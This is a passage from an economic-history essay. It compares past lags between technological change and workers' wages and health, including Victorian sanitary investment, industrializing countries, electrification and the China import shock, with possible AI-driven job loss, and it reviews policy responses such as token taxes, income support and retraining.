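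In Szreter's account, the deadlock ended when Parliament widened the vote in town elections in 1869. Joseph Chamberlain, an industrialist who became mayor of Birmingham, realised that he could bypass the small ratepayers and appeal directly to working-class voters. Large employers supported him too, because healthier workers were more productive.

People knew that industrial towns were dangerous, but they waited some thirty years to pay for improvements. Officials had published the towns' death rates since the early 1840s and called many of the deaths preventable. Davenport disputes Szreter's view that the towns became deadlier in the 1830s and 1840s, but Szreter's political argument does not depend on it.

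### Did poorer voters want to spend more?

Evidence from town accounts supports only part of Szreter's explanation. In *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, Chapman followed 150 towns from 1867 to 1900. The share of men who could vote varied between towns, partly because local officials interpreted the rules differently. Chapman compared each town with itself over time, after removing year-to-year changes that affected all towns.

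Towns spent the most per person when about half of adult men could vote. Extending the vote from the rich to the middle class raised spending, but extending it further to the poor reduced it by up to 25% of the typical town's spending. Towns where the reforms of 1869 to 1878 brought in poor voters also increased their spending more slowly than other towns.

Chapman suggests that poor families preferred to keep their money for food. In the example above, the other 8,000 households pay nothing for sewers, but in reality landlords could pass the rates on to them through higher rents. A family short of food might reasonably vote against sewers that would raise its rent. An earlier study of similar data found different results, which Chapman attributes to its smaller sample.

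This makes it doubtful that working-class votes led towns to spend more. Chapman's method can't explain why nearly all towns spent more after 1870, because it removes changes common to all of them. National laws are a more likely cause. The Public Health Acts of 1866, 1872 and 1875 required towns to provide clean water and sewers and gave them access to cheap loans.

### How many deaths did the investment prevent?

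The English death rate fell from 22 per 1,000 people in 1851 to 18 in 1900, while towns' infrastructure debt grew more than eightfold. Chapman (2017), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain’s urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, tried to estimate how much of the fall in towns came from this spending. He used each town's outstanding loans per person as a measure of what it had built, and matched them to deaths in about 400 districts over four decades. About a quarter of the loans paid for water, a quarter for sewers and an eighth for streets.

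A simple comparison is misleading, because unhealthy towns had more reason to invest. It even makes investment look harmful. Chapman therefore made two further estimates:

- **Comparing each district with itself.** After allowing for changes that affected all districts, investment explained 22 to 25% of the fall in deaths. This is probably too low, because towns may have built more when they expected health to get worse.
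- **Using earlier investment.** A town's loans in one decade strongly predict its loans in the next, but cannot be a response to the later decade's deaths. Using only the variation that earlier loans predict, investment explained 54 to 60% of the fall.

Several checks suggest that the effect was real. Investment was not linked to deaths in childbirth or from violence, which sewers should not affect. It was also not linked to deaths in nearby rural areas, and its effect was largest for waterborne diseases.

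The higher estimate still depends on the strong assumption that earlier investment affected later deaths only through the later stock of infrastructure. A well-run council might have borrowed heavily for infrastructure in one decade and inspected housing better in the next, and the method would attribute the whole resulting fall in deaths to infrastructure. Chapman treats the estimate as an upper limit.

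In *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* (2022), Aidt, Davenport and Gray found a smaller effect using better measures. Town debt is a poor measure of sanitary investment because it included money for gasworks and trams, and it shrank as towns repaid it even though the sewers remained. Aidt and colleagues instead added up what towns had spent on water and sewers each year. They also used deaths within the exact area each council governed, which limited them to the 16 largest towns outside London.

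In the 11 of these towns that owned their waterworks, sewers accounted for about 13% of the fall in death rates between 1880 and 1909. Investment in water had no clear effect of its own in these years, but sewers reduced deaths only where a town had also invested enough in water. Earlier water schemes may have achieved more. In Manchester, Salford, Leeds and Liverpool, they could account for 39% of the fall in infant deaths between 1845 and 1884, although four towns are a very small sample.

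Aidt and colleagues found a result like Chapman's only when they included the 1860s. Debt explained 35% of the fall in deaths in their towns with that decade included but 11% without it, and the smaller figure could have been due to chance. Records of town debt begin only in 1867, so the figures for the 1860s are the least reliable. Bernard Harris and Andrew Hinde doubt that investment mattered much, because death rates fell in both town and country, whatever local authorities spent.

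For the late nineteenth century, a contribution of an eighth to a quarter therefore looks like a safer estimate than 60%. That is still many lives, and earlier investment could have saved some of the people who died while ratepayers resisted it.

### Pay recovered before most of the reforms

In Crafts's figures, the consumption wage rose by 30% between 1830 and 1850. During those years, most working men had no vote, unions had few secure rights, and schooling was neither free nor compulsory. Institutions introduced in the 1860s and 1870s cannot have caused a rise that began in the 1830s.

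Some reforms came early enough. Workers could form unions from 1824, and limits on children's hours may have helped adults by reducing competition for jobs. But unions had only about 750,000 members even in 1888, and the factory inspectors of the 1830s could hardly have changed pay across the country. The 1834 Poor Law probably pushed wages down, because it made refusing a bad job harder.

The timing therefore fits economic causes better than political ones. The economic cause may have been the capital accumulation that Allen emphasises, or easing pressure on food and housing costs. Institutions may have mattered more later. Allen estimates that real wages grew faster than output per worker from 1860 to 1900, when unions and working-class voters gained power.

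The timing of the health gains fits political causes better. Life expectancy began to rise in the 1870s, when towns began to invest heavily, although scarlet fever also became milder around then.

If British wages recovered because investment made workers more valuable, and investment in AI does not do the same, incomes will depend much more on political decisions than they did in 1840.

### What exists now that did not exist in 1840

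Rich countries now have unemployment insurance and public spending on health care, and nearly all their adult citizens can vote. These countries also publish employment figures every month, whereas historians are still trying to reconstruct what British workers earned during early industrialization.

Governments can use these tools quickly. In March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April, yet poverty fell that year on the Census Bureau's measure that counts government benefits. But the pandemic hit everyone at once, and most people expected it to pass. AI may take jobs gradually from a minority of workers, which would give politicians less reason to hurry.

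Unemployment insurance also has gaps where AI is most likely to cause harm. Most American states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and only to people with recent earnings, so a graduate who hasn't found a job usually gets nothing. Denmark pays for up to two years and also covers new graduates who join an unemployment fund. In India, most workers have informal jobs without unemployment insurance.

Health care differs as much. A British worker who loses a job keeps access to the National Health Service, but about half of Americans get their health insurance through an employer. In 2025, Congress passed a law that will also require many adults on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, to work or do similar activities for 80 hours a month. States must start applying it by January 2027.

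All these programmes need money, and about half of tax revenue in rich countries comes from income tax and social insurance contributions, most of which people pay out of their wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)]

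Here α is capital's share of national income, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share is 60%, the maximum is 46% of GDP. If labour's share halves to 30%, the maximum falls to 26%. The government would lose much of its main source of revenue just as more people needed support.

### Taxes on AI and public ownership

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that providers usually charge for. At a 10% rate, $1 of use would produce 10 cents of tax. Cloud companies, which run the computers, would check how many tokens each AI provider had sold. If the count was unreliable, they would charge a standard rate based on average use or inspect the system directly. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would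 also receive revenue.

To avoid discouraging investment, the proposal taxes only final consumers and exempts sales between businesses. A company that replaces its customer service staff with AI would therefore pay no tax on the tokens it uses. This may be sensible for raising revenue, but it would not remove the tax advantage of replacing workers, which Irwin and colleagues give as a reason for taxing automation. The tax would raise less as tokens became cheaper, unless use grew as fast as prices fell. People who run models on their own computers could avoid it altogether.

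Other proposals go further. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a report calling for a "robot tax" on large companies and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. The following month, senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Better figures would help, but a government can measure a problem for decades without solving it, as happened in Victorian towns.

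China's 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy says everyone should share in the benefits. To achieve this, Zhang Yi proposes measures such as linking pay negotiations to productivity in industries that use a lot of AI, regularly comparing pay and productivity figures, and making working hours more flexible where productivity has clearly risen. Zhang also argues that China's open-source AI models spread the gains from the start because more businesses can use them. But cheap models help workers only if businesses pass on the savings, and a national goal without enforcement has the same weakness as the Factory Act of 1831.

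Public ownership would give people an income from AI that does not depend on having a job. The American government took about a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but citizens receive no payments from it. The 2025 law that changed Medicaid also puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. That is far too little to replace a wage, and adults who lose their jobs get nothing from the program.

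Alaska went further in 1982, when it began paying every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of payments large enough to live on.

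### Retraining, wage insurance and cash

Retraining has worked for some displaced workers. Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Officials differed in how readily they approved applications, so he could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. In randomized trials, courses designed around particular employers' needs have also raised pay by more than a tenth. Such courses depend on knowing which jobs will last, which is harder to predict if AI keeps improving.

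Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The same American programme offered it to workers aged 50 or over, so Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below that age. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the cost. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022. Wage insurance would help an experienced worker who had to take a lower-paid job because of AI, but not someone who had never had a job or could not find another.

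Cash helps both groups. In a trial by the research organisation OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains then faded. The trial took place when jobs were available, so it can't show how people would fare on such payments if work were scarce.

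Money may also replace only part of what people lose when they lose their jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the pay. A third valued the work itself most, and others most valued the companionship or status it gave them. A fifth said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income 20% above their salary. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI causes large job losses, but might not be enough.

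The answers also show how much income support could do. Most people said they would leave their job if they could keep their full salary, and the typical worker motivated by pay would leave for 70% of it. These choices are hypothetical, and quitting a job is different from losing one. Still, American unemployment benefits usually replace less than half of previous pay, so lack of money is likely to be most people's first problem.

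### Would workers keep enough power to claim a share?

A strike works because the employer loses output. If AI can do the strikers' jobs, the employer loses little, and workers can no longer demand much. Irwin and colleagues extend this argument to governments, citing research on the "gradual disempowerment" of citizens. Governments look after citizens partly because they need their work and taxes, so a government that got most of its revenue from AI could ignore them with little loss. Irwin and colleagues therefore want new taxes in place before that happens.

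They compare this future to countries that live on oil revenue, where they say most citizens are very poor. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, two of their three examples. Both governments have often spent generously on citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, and it shares its wealth. Comparing Norway with Saudi Arabia and Oman suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter most.

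The most obvious reply to the worry is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. British weavers in the 1820s had neither bargaining power nor votes, but pensioners today show that voters can do well without the power to strike. Since 2011, Britain has generally raised its state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%, because politicians want pensioners' support.

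Pensioners are an encouraging example but an unusual one, because there are many of them, they vote at high rates, and almost everyone expects to become one. Displaced translators or call-centre workers are a small share of voters, and other people may benefit from cheaper services. They would need allies, like the coalition of large employers and workers that Chamberlain built to support spending in Birmingham. If AI replaced most workers, the losers would be a majority, but by then AI's owners might have far more money to influence elections.

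People who lose work to AI may also have no vote in the country that taxes the profits. If AI replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines and the profits go to American companies, Filipino voters cannot decide how the United States taxes those profits. A token tax would let the Philippines tax AI that people use there, but not AI that answers American customers' calls in place of Filipino workers.

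## Was a long lag the rule in other technological transitions?

Britain industrialized before anyone understood how infections spread. Its population was growing at record speed, and it was at war with France for more than twenty years. It also had to invent the machines that later industrializers could buy. Each of these may have lengthened the lag between rising output and rising living standards, but one country's history can't show how much each contributed.

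*The Past and Future of Work* argues that people debating automation often mention earlier technologies but rarely study them in depth. A fair comparison would choose cases by the size of the technological change, because a sample of famous disasters will always show long lags. It would also compare pay with output over the same years and look at health separately. Even then, the cases would not be independent. Sweden bought foreign machines and sent emigrants to America, so its history partly depends on events in other countries.

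### Pay in the later industrializers

Germany had a lag about as long as Britain's. *Real Wages in Germany during the First Phase of Industrialization, 1850-1889* (Pfister, 2018) combines new wage series for industry and urban trades with new indices of food prices and rents. It finds that real wages hardly grew during the first burst of industrialization, from the 1840s to the early 1870s, and rose quickly only from the 1880s. Meanwhile, output per head grew by about 1.5% a year between 1850 and 1870, or 35% in total, according to *Conclusions* (Steckel and Floud, 1997), which compares eight countries. Workers' incomes did fluctuate less from the 1870s, before their pay began to rise quickly, because industry offered more kinds of work and cheap grain arrived from abroad.

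Swedish workers did much better. *Economic Growth and the Development of Real Wages* (Ericsson and Molinder, 2020) uses daily wage rates that officials collected to check the cost of public buildings. The real pay of unskilled building workers was flat from 1831 until the 1850s. From 1855 to 1900 it grew by 2% a year, faster than both GDP per head and the pay of skilled workers, reaching about 2.4 times its starting level. Pay barely lagged behind output during the flat period, because output per head grew by only about 0.25% a year between 1820 and 1850.

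Ericsson and Molinder credit emigration and a labour market in which pay differed little between town and country. Sweden's population grew by about 0.7% a year between 1870 and 1914, from 4.2 to 5.7 million, while almost a million people left, mostly for the United States. If they had stayed, growth would have been about 1.1% a year, close to Britain's rate between 1770 and 1820. Sandberg and Steckel (1997), in *Was Industrialization Hazardous to Your Health?*, are less sure that emigration helped those who remained. If emigration did help them, Sweden is a limited precedent for AI, because displaced workers can't escape a technology by emigrating if it spreads everywhere at once.

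Workers fared worse in Norway and Denmark than in Sweden. Wages trailed output in Norway from about 1840 to the mid-1870s and in Denmark in the 1850s and 1860s, although they caught up somewhat in both countries in the last two decades of the century.

The length of Japan's lag depends on when the countryside ran out of spare workers, who held down factory pay. The economists John Fei and Gustav Ranis dated this to around the First World War, some thirty years after industrialization began, while Ryoshin Minami dated it to about 1960.

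### Health in the later industrializers

Steckel and Floud found that men's average height fell markedly during industrialization in Britain, the United States and Australia. In Germany, it fell for men born between 1860 and 1872 and again for those born between 1879 and 1885, but recovered in between. They found no such decline in France, the Netherlands, Sweden or Japan.

Differences in how armies recruited may partly explain this pattern. The four countries without a decline in height conscripted young men, while the British, American and Australian records come mostly from volunteers. The average height of volunteers can fall in a boom even if the population's does not.

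Crowding is another possible explanation. Steckel (1999), in *Industrialization and Health in Historical Perspective*, compared the eight countries at the time of their most intense industrial change and fitted this line:

average male height in cm = 174.07 − (0.153 × percentage of people living in towns)

By this formula, men in a country that was 50% urban would be 4.6 cm shorter than men in one that was 20% urban. With only eight countries, the relationship could easily be due to chance. It becomes much stronger without Australia, whose people were both tall and urban, but leaving out the country that fits worst is not a convincing test. The result also depends on Japan, which was the most urban country and had the shortest men, possibly in part for genetic reasons.

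There is better evidence that sanitary knowledge helped. By the 1880s most doctors accepted that germs cause disease, so towns that grew later had a better idea of what to spend money on. Japan's life expectancy rose from about 38 years in 1880–1900 to 44 in 1900–1920, although more than half of its people lived in towns. Sweden's rose from 45 years in 1870 to nearly 58 in 1910, during the country's fastest decades of industrial growth.

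Sweden had other advantages. Around 1900, about 65% of its industrial workers worked outside the cities, near forests and mines. The state had trained midwives since the eighteenth century, and the church and schools taught hygiene to a mostly literate population. Stockholm improved its water and sewers in the 1860s, and typhus deaths soon fell. Swedish children suffered badly in the late 1840s and early 1850s, but Sandberg and Steckel blame poor harvests and population growth, since rapid industrialization had not yet begun.

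The Spanish textile town of Alcoy is the only one of these places with a composite welfare measure like the one for England. On Gallardo-Albarrán and García-Gómez's index, in which 1910 is 100, men's welfare rose from 60 in 1860 to 93 in 1877, but gained only 7 more points by 1910. Migrants crowded into a narrow valley, and by the end of the century working-class districts held about 2,500 people per hectare. Life expectancy stopped rising, and after 1900 sharply rising rents cancelled out higher money wages. The town nearly doubled its sanitary spending per person in the following decade, which improved health, but real wages did not return to their 1900 level until after the First World War.

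Alcoy's early gains are less encouraging than they look, because its factories date from the 1820s and the index starts in 1860. The index misses roughly the first forty years of industrialization, the stage at which welfare may have fallen in England.

### Electrification and mass production

The United States offers a longer view, because its census has recorded people's occupations since the nineteenth century. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used it to measure "churn", or how much the mix of jobs changed in each decade:

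churn = sum over all occupations of the change in each one's share of jobs, ignoring plus and minus signs

The fall in sales work from 10.8% to 9.1% of jobs between 2012 and 2022, for example, adds 1.7 points to occupational churn. Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when people were leaving farms and railways for office, construction and repair work, and lowest between 1990 and 2017. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), a separate study of 1850 to 2015, also found churn at a historic low.

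Median American family income roughly doubled after inflation between 1947 and 1973, when the mix of jobs was changing rapidly. Typical pay grew slowly in the decades that followed, when the mix changed more slowly. Rapid change in the mix of jobs can therefore coincide with rising pay, though strong unions, more schooling and low immigration also helped in the earlier period.

But churn is a poor measure of hardship. Deming and colleagues sort jobs into about 20 broad groups. Britain's hand-loom weavers and the factory workers who replaced them would both count as production workers in such a scheme, so the weavers' ruin would hardly affect measured churn.

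Electricity spread slowly. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. Factories had electrified just half of their capacity by the early 1920s. Steam-powered factories had to arrange their machines around heavy central driveshafts. Owners gained most from electricity when they rebuilt factories around a production line, which took money and time.

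Whether wages lagged early in this transition again depends on how prices are measured. In 1930 the economist Paul Douglas concluded that real wages in manufacturing had hardly risen between 1890 and 1914. Albert Rees later built a better price index, using mail-order catalogues and advertisements for rented homes, and found that real hourly pay had risen by 37%. That is about 1.3% a year, so pay did not stagnate, but it may have lagged behind output per head, which grew by 2.2% a year between 1880 and 1910.

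Mass production also gave workers some bargaining power. In 1913 Ford had to hire more than 52,000 men to maintain a workforce of about 14,000, because so many quit the monotonous assembly line. The next year it roughly doubled basic pay to five dollars a day. The line made each worker productive enough for Ford to afford the raise, but it still couldn't run without workers, so Ford needed to pay enough to keep them.

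New jobs also appeared in occupations that ordinary workers could enter. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*, the occupations that grew fastest and gained the most new job titles between 1940 and 1980 included bookkeepers, foremen and mechanics. After 1980, growth shifted towards information technology.

Some people still lost their livelihoods. From about 1920, the telephone company AT&T replaced its operators, mostly young women, with automatic switches, city by city. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the next generation of young women was no less likely to have a job, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years later, the women who had been operators when their city switched over were more likely than similar operators elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or not working.

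### Computing and American pay since 1980

A post on the blog Conversable Economist suggests that recent American decades resemble Engels' pause, with new technology, high profits and stagnant pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, estimates that output per hour grew by 62% between 1979 and 2020, while hourly pay grew by 17.5% for production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about four fifths of private-sector employees.

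That figure includes benefits such as health insurance, which have become a larger share of employers' spending on workers. Studies that count only wages find even slower growth. The choice of price index matters more. Critics think the official indices don't fully account for new and better products, and so overstate inflation. If prices really rose 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the index shows, pay grew by 33% over these 41 years instead of 17.5%. Even then, typical pay grew only about half as much as output per hour.

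Taxes and government benefits narrowed the gap further. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that, with both included, the incomes of households in the middle of the distribution grew by about half between 1979 and 2018. Part of that growth came from extra hours of work as more women took jobs.

This generation-long lag in pay differs from Allen's Engels' pause, in which capital was scarce and its owners received the gains. Interest rates in the United States fell for most of this period, which suggests that capital was plentiful. Much of the gain went to highly paid employees, and labour's share of income did not clearly fall until after 2000. Productivity growth was also slow for most of the period, so computers did not produce the sudden abundance assumed in the comparison with AI.

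It is also unclear how much computers contributed to the lag. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that when productivity grew one percentage point faster, typical pay grew 0.7 to 1 point faster. Productivity growth was apparently still raising pay while other forces, such as weaker unions and foreign competition, held it down.

The pattern has changed recently. Deming and colleagues found that low-paid and middle-paid jobs shrank as a share of employment between 2016 and 2022, while the share of high-paid jobs rose by about 4 percentage points. Retailers employed 850,000 fewer sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, even though the economy added 19 million jobs over that period. Low-paid workers who kept their jobs did better, because employers had to compete for them after the pandemic.

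### Import competition from China

Competition from Chinese imports affected American factory workers much as a cheap machine would have, and economists have followed the same places and people for two decades. The competition grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s and levelled off around 2010. It eliminated an estimated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the most exposed areas still had lower employment rates and lower incomes per person in 2019. Shoppers everywhere gained from cheaper goods. Even with generous estimates of that gain, average real income fell in a substantial number of areas, so these places had a welfare dip, at least in income, and not just a lag.

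In a later study with two other economists, they found that the number of jobs in exposed areas had more than recovered by 2019. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care and restaurants, and went largely to young adults and immigrants who had not worked there before. Former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs and never fully regained their lost earnings. So even when an area recovers in 10 or 20 years, many of the people who lived through the shock may not.

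### How the cases compare

| Transition | Length of lag | Who lost most | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1790–1830 | About 40 years in purchasing power | Hand-loom weavers, hand spinners, farm labourers | Disputed: more capital or cheaper necessities |
| Germany, 1840s–1880 | 30 to 40 years in pay | Industrial and urban workers | A second phase of industry, helped by cheap imported grain |
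| Sweden, 1855–1900 | None in pay | No large group of wage earners | Not applicable |
| Japan, from the 1880s | About 30 to 70 years in pay | Unskilled workers | Spare farm labour ran out |
| Alcoy, 1877–1910 | At least 33 years of slow gains or none | Farm workers, and women in industry after 1900 | Sanitary spending helped health; wages recovered after the war |
| US electrification, 1890–1929 | Some lag in pay before 1914, but no stagnation | Telephone operators and others in replaced trades | Less immigration and new middle-paid jobs |
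| US computing, from 1979 | About 35 years in typical pay | Men without a degree | Partly, a shortage of low-paid workers |
| US import competition, from 2000 | Nearly 20 years in exposed areas | Older factory workers | New workers in service jobs; many of the original workers never recovered |

Long lags were common but not inevitable. They tended to occur where employers could draw on many extra workers, as in Britain, Japan and probably Germany, and where new jobs did not suit the people who had lost old ones. They were shorter or absent where labour was becoming scarce or technology created middling jobs that were quick to learn. Eight cases are too few to show that any of these conditions was a cause, especially since most of the countries that did well also had better schools and started later.

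### Would a faster technology mean a shorter lag?

Deming and colleagues expect AI's effects on work to unfold over many decades, as those of steam and electricity did. AI can spread faster than they did because it runs on computers and networks that businesses already own. ChatGPT attracted more than a billion weekly users in about four years. But many of them use it for small tasks, and companies may have to reorganize their work, as factory owners did with electricity, before AI changes how many people they need.

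The speed of the decline matters because people retire at a fairly fixed rate. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every stage. Retirement then removes a fortieth of the original workforce each year, and if nobody new enters:

share of workers who must leave mid-career = share of jobs lost − (years ÷ 40)

If half the jobs disappear over 20 years, retirement can absorb the whole loss. If they disappear in 5 years, only 12.5% of the workforce retires in that time, and another 37.5% must find different work.

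This rule fits several of the cases. Farming's share of American jobs fell by 20 to 25% a decade for almost a century, about as fast as farmers would have retired, so much of the adjustment could come from farmers' children choosing other work. Hand-loom weaving lost 44% of its workers between 1831 and 1839, more than twice what retirement could absorb. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, also more than the 25% that retirement could absorb in a decade, and the losses were concentrated in certain towns.

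By this measure, AI has not yet displaced workers quickly. The American payroll records fit a slow decline in which mid-career workers keep their jobs but beginners find fewer openings.

If AI starts to replace experienced workers within a few years, the economy as a whole might recover sooner than Britain's did, because cheaper services and new kinds of work would also arrive sooner. But individual workers would probably lose more, because other things would not speed up to match. A 45-year-old accountant would still need years to qualify for another profession, housing in growing cities would take as long to build as before, and governments may be no quicker to agree on permanent reforms.

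Faster spread would shorten the lag most if AI then stopped changing for a while. Factory towns were able to start rebuilding after 2010 because Chinese competition had levelled off. If AI keeps improving, people may retrain for work that AI can do by the time they qualify, and a series of short disruptions could together last as long as one slow disruption.
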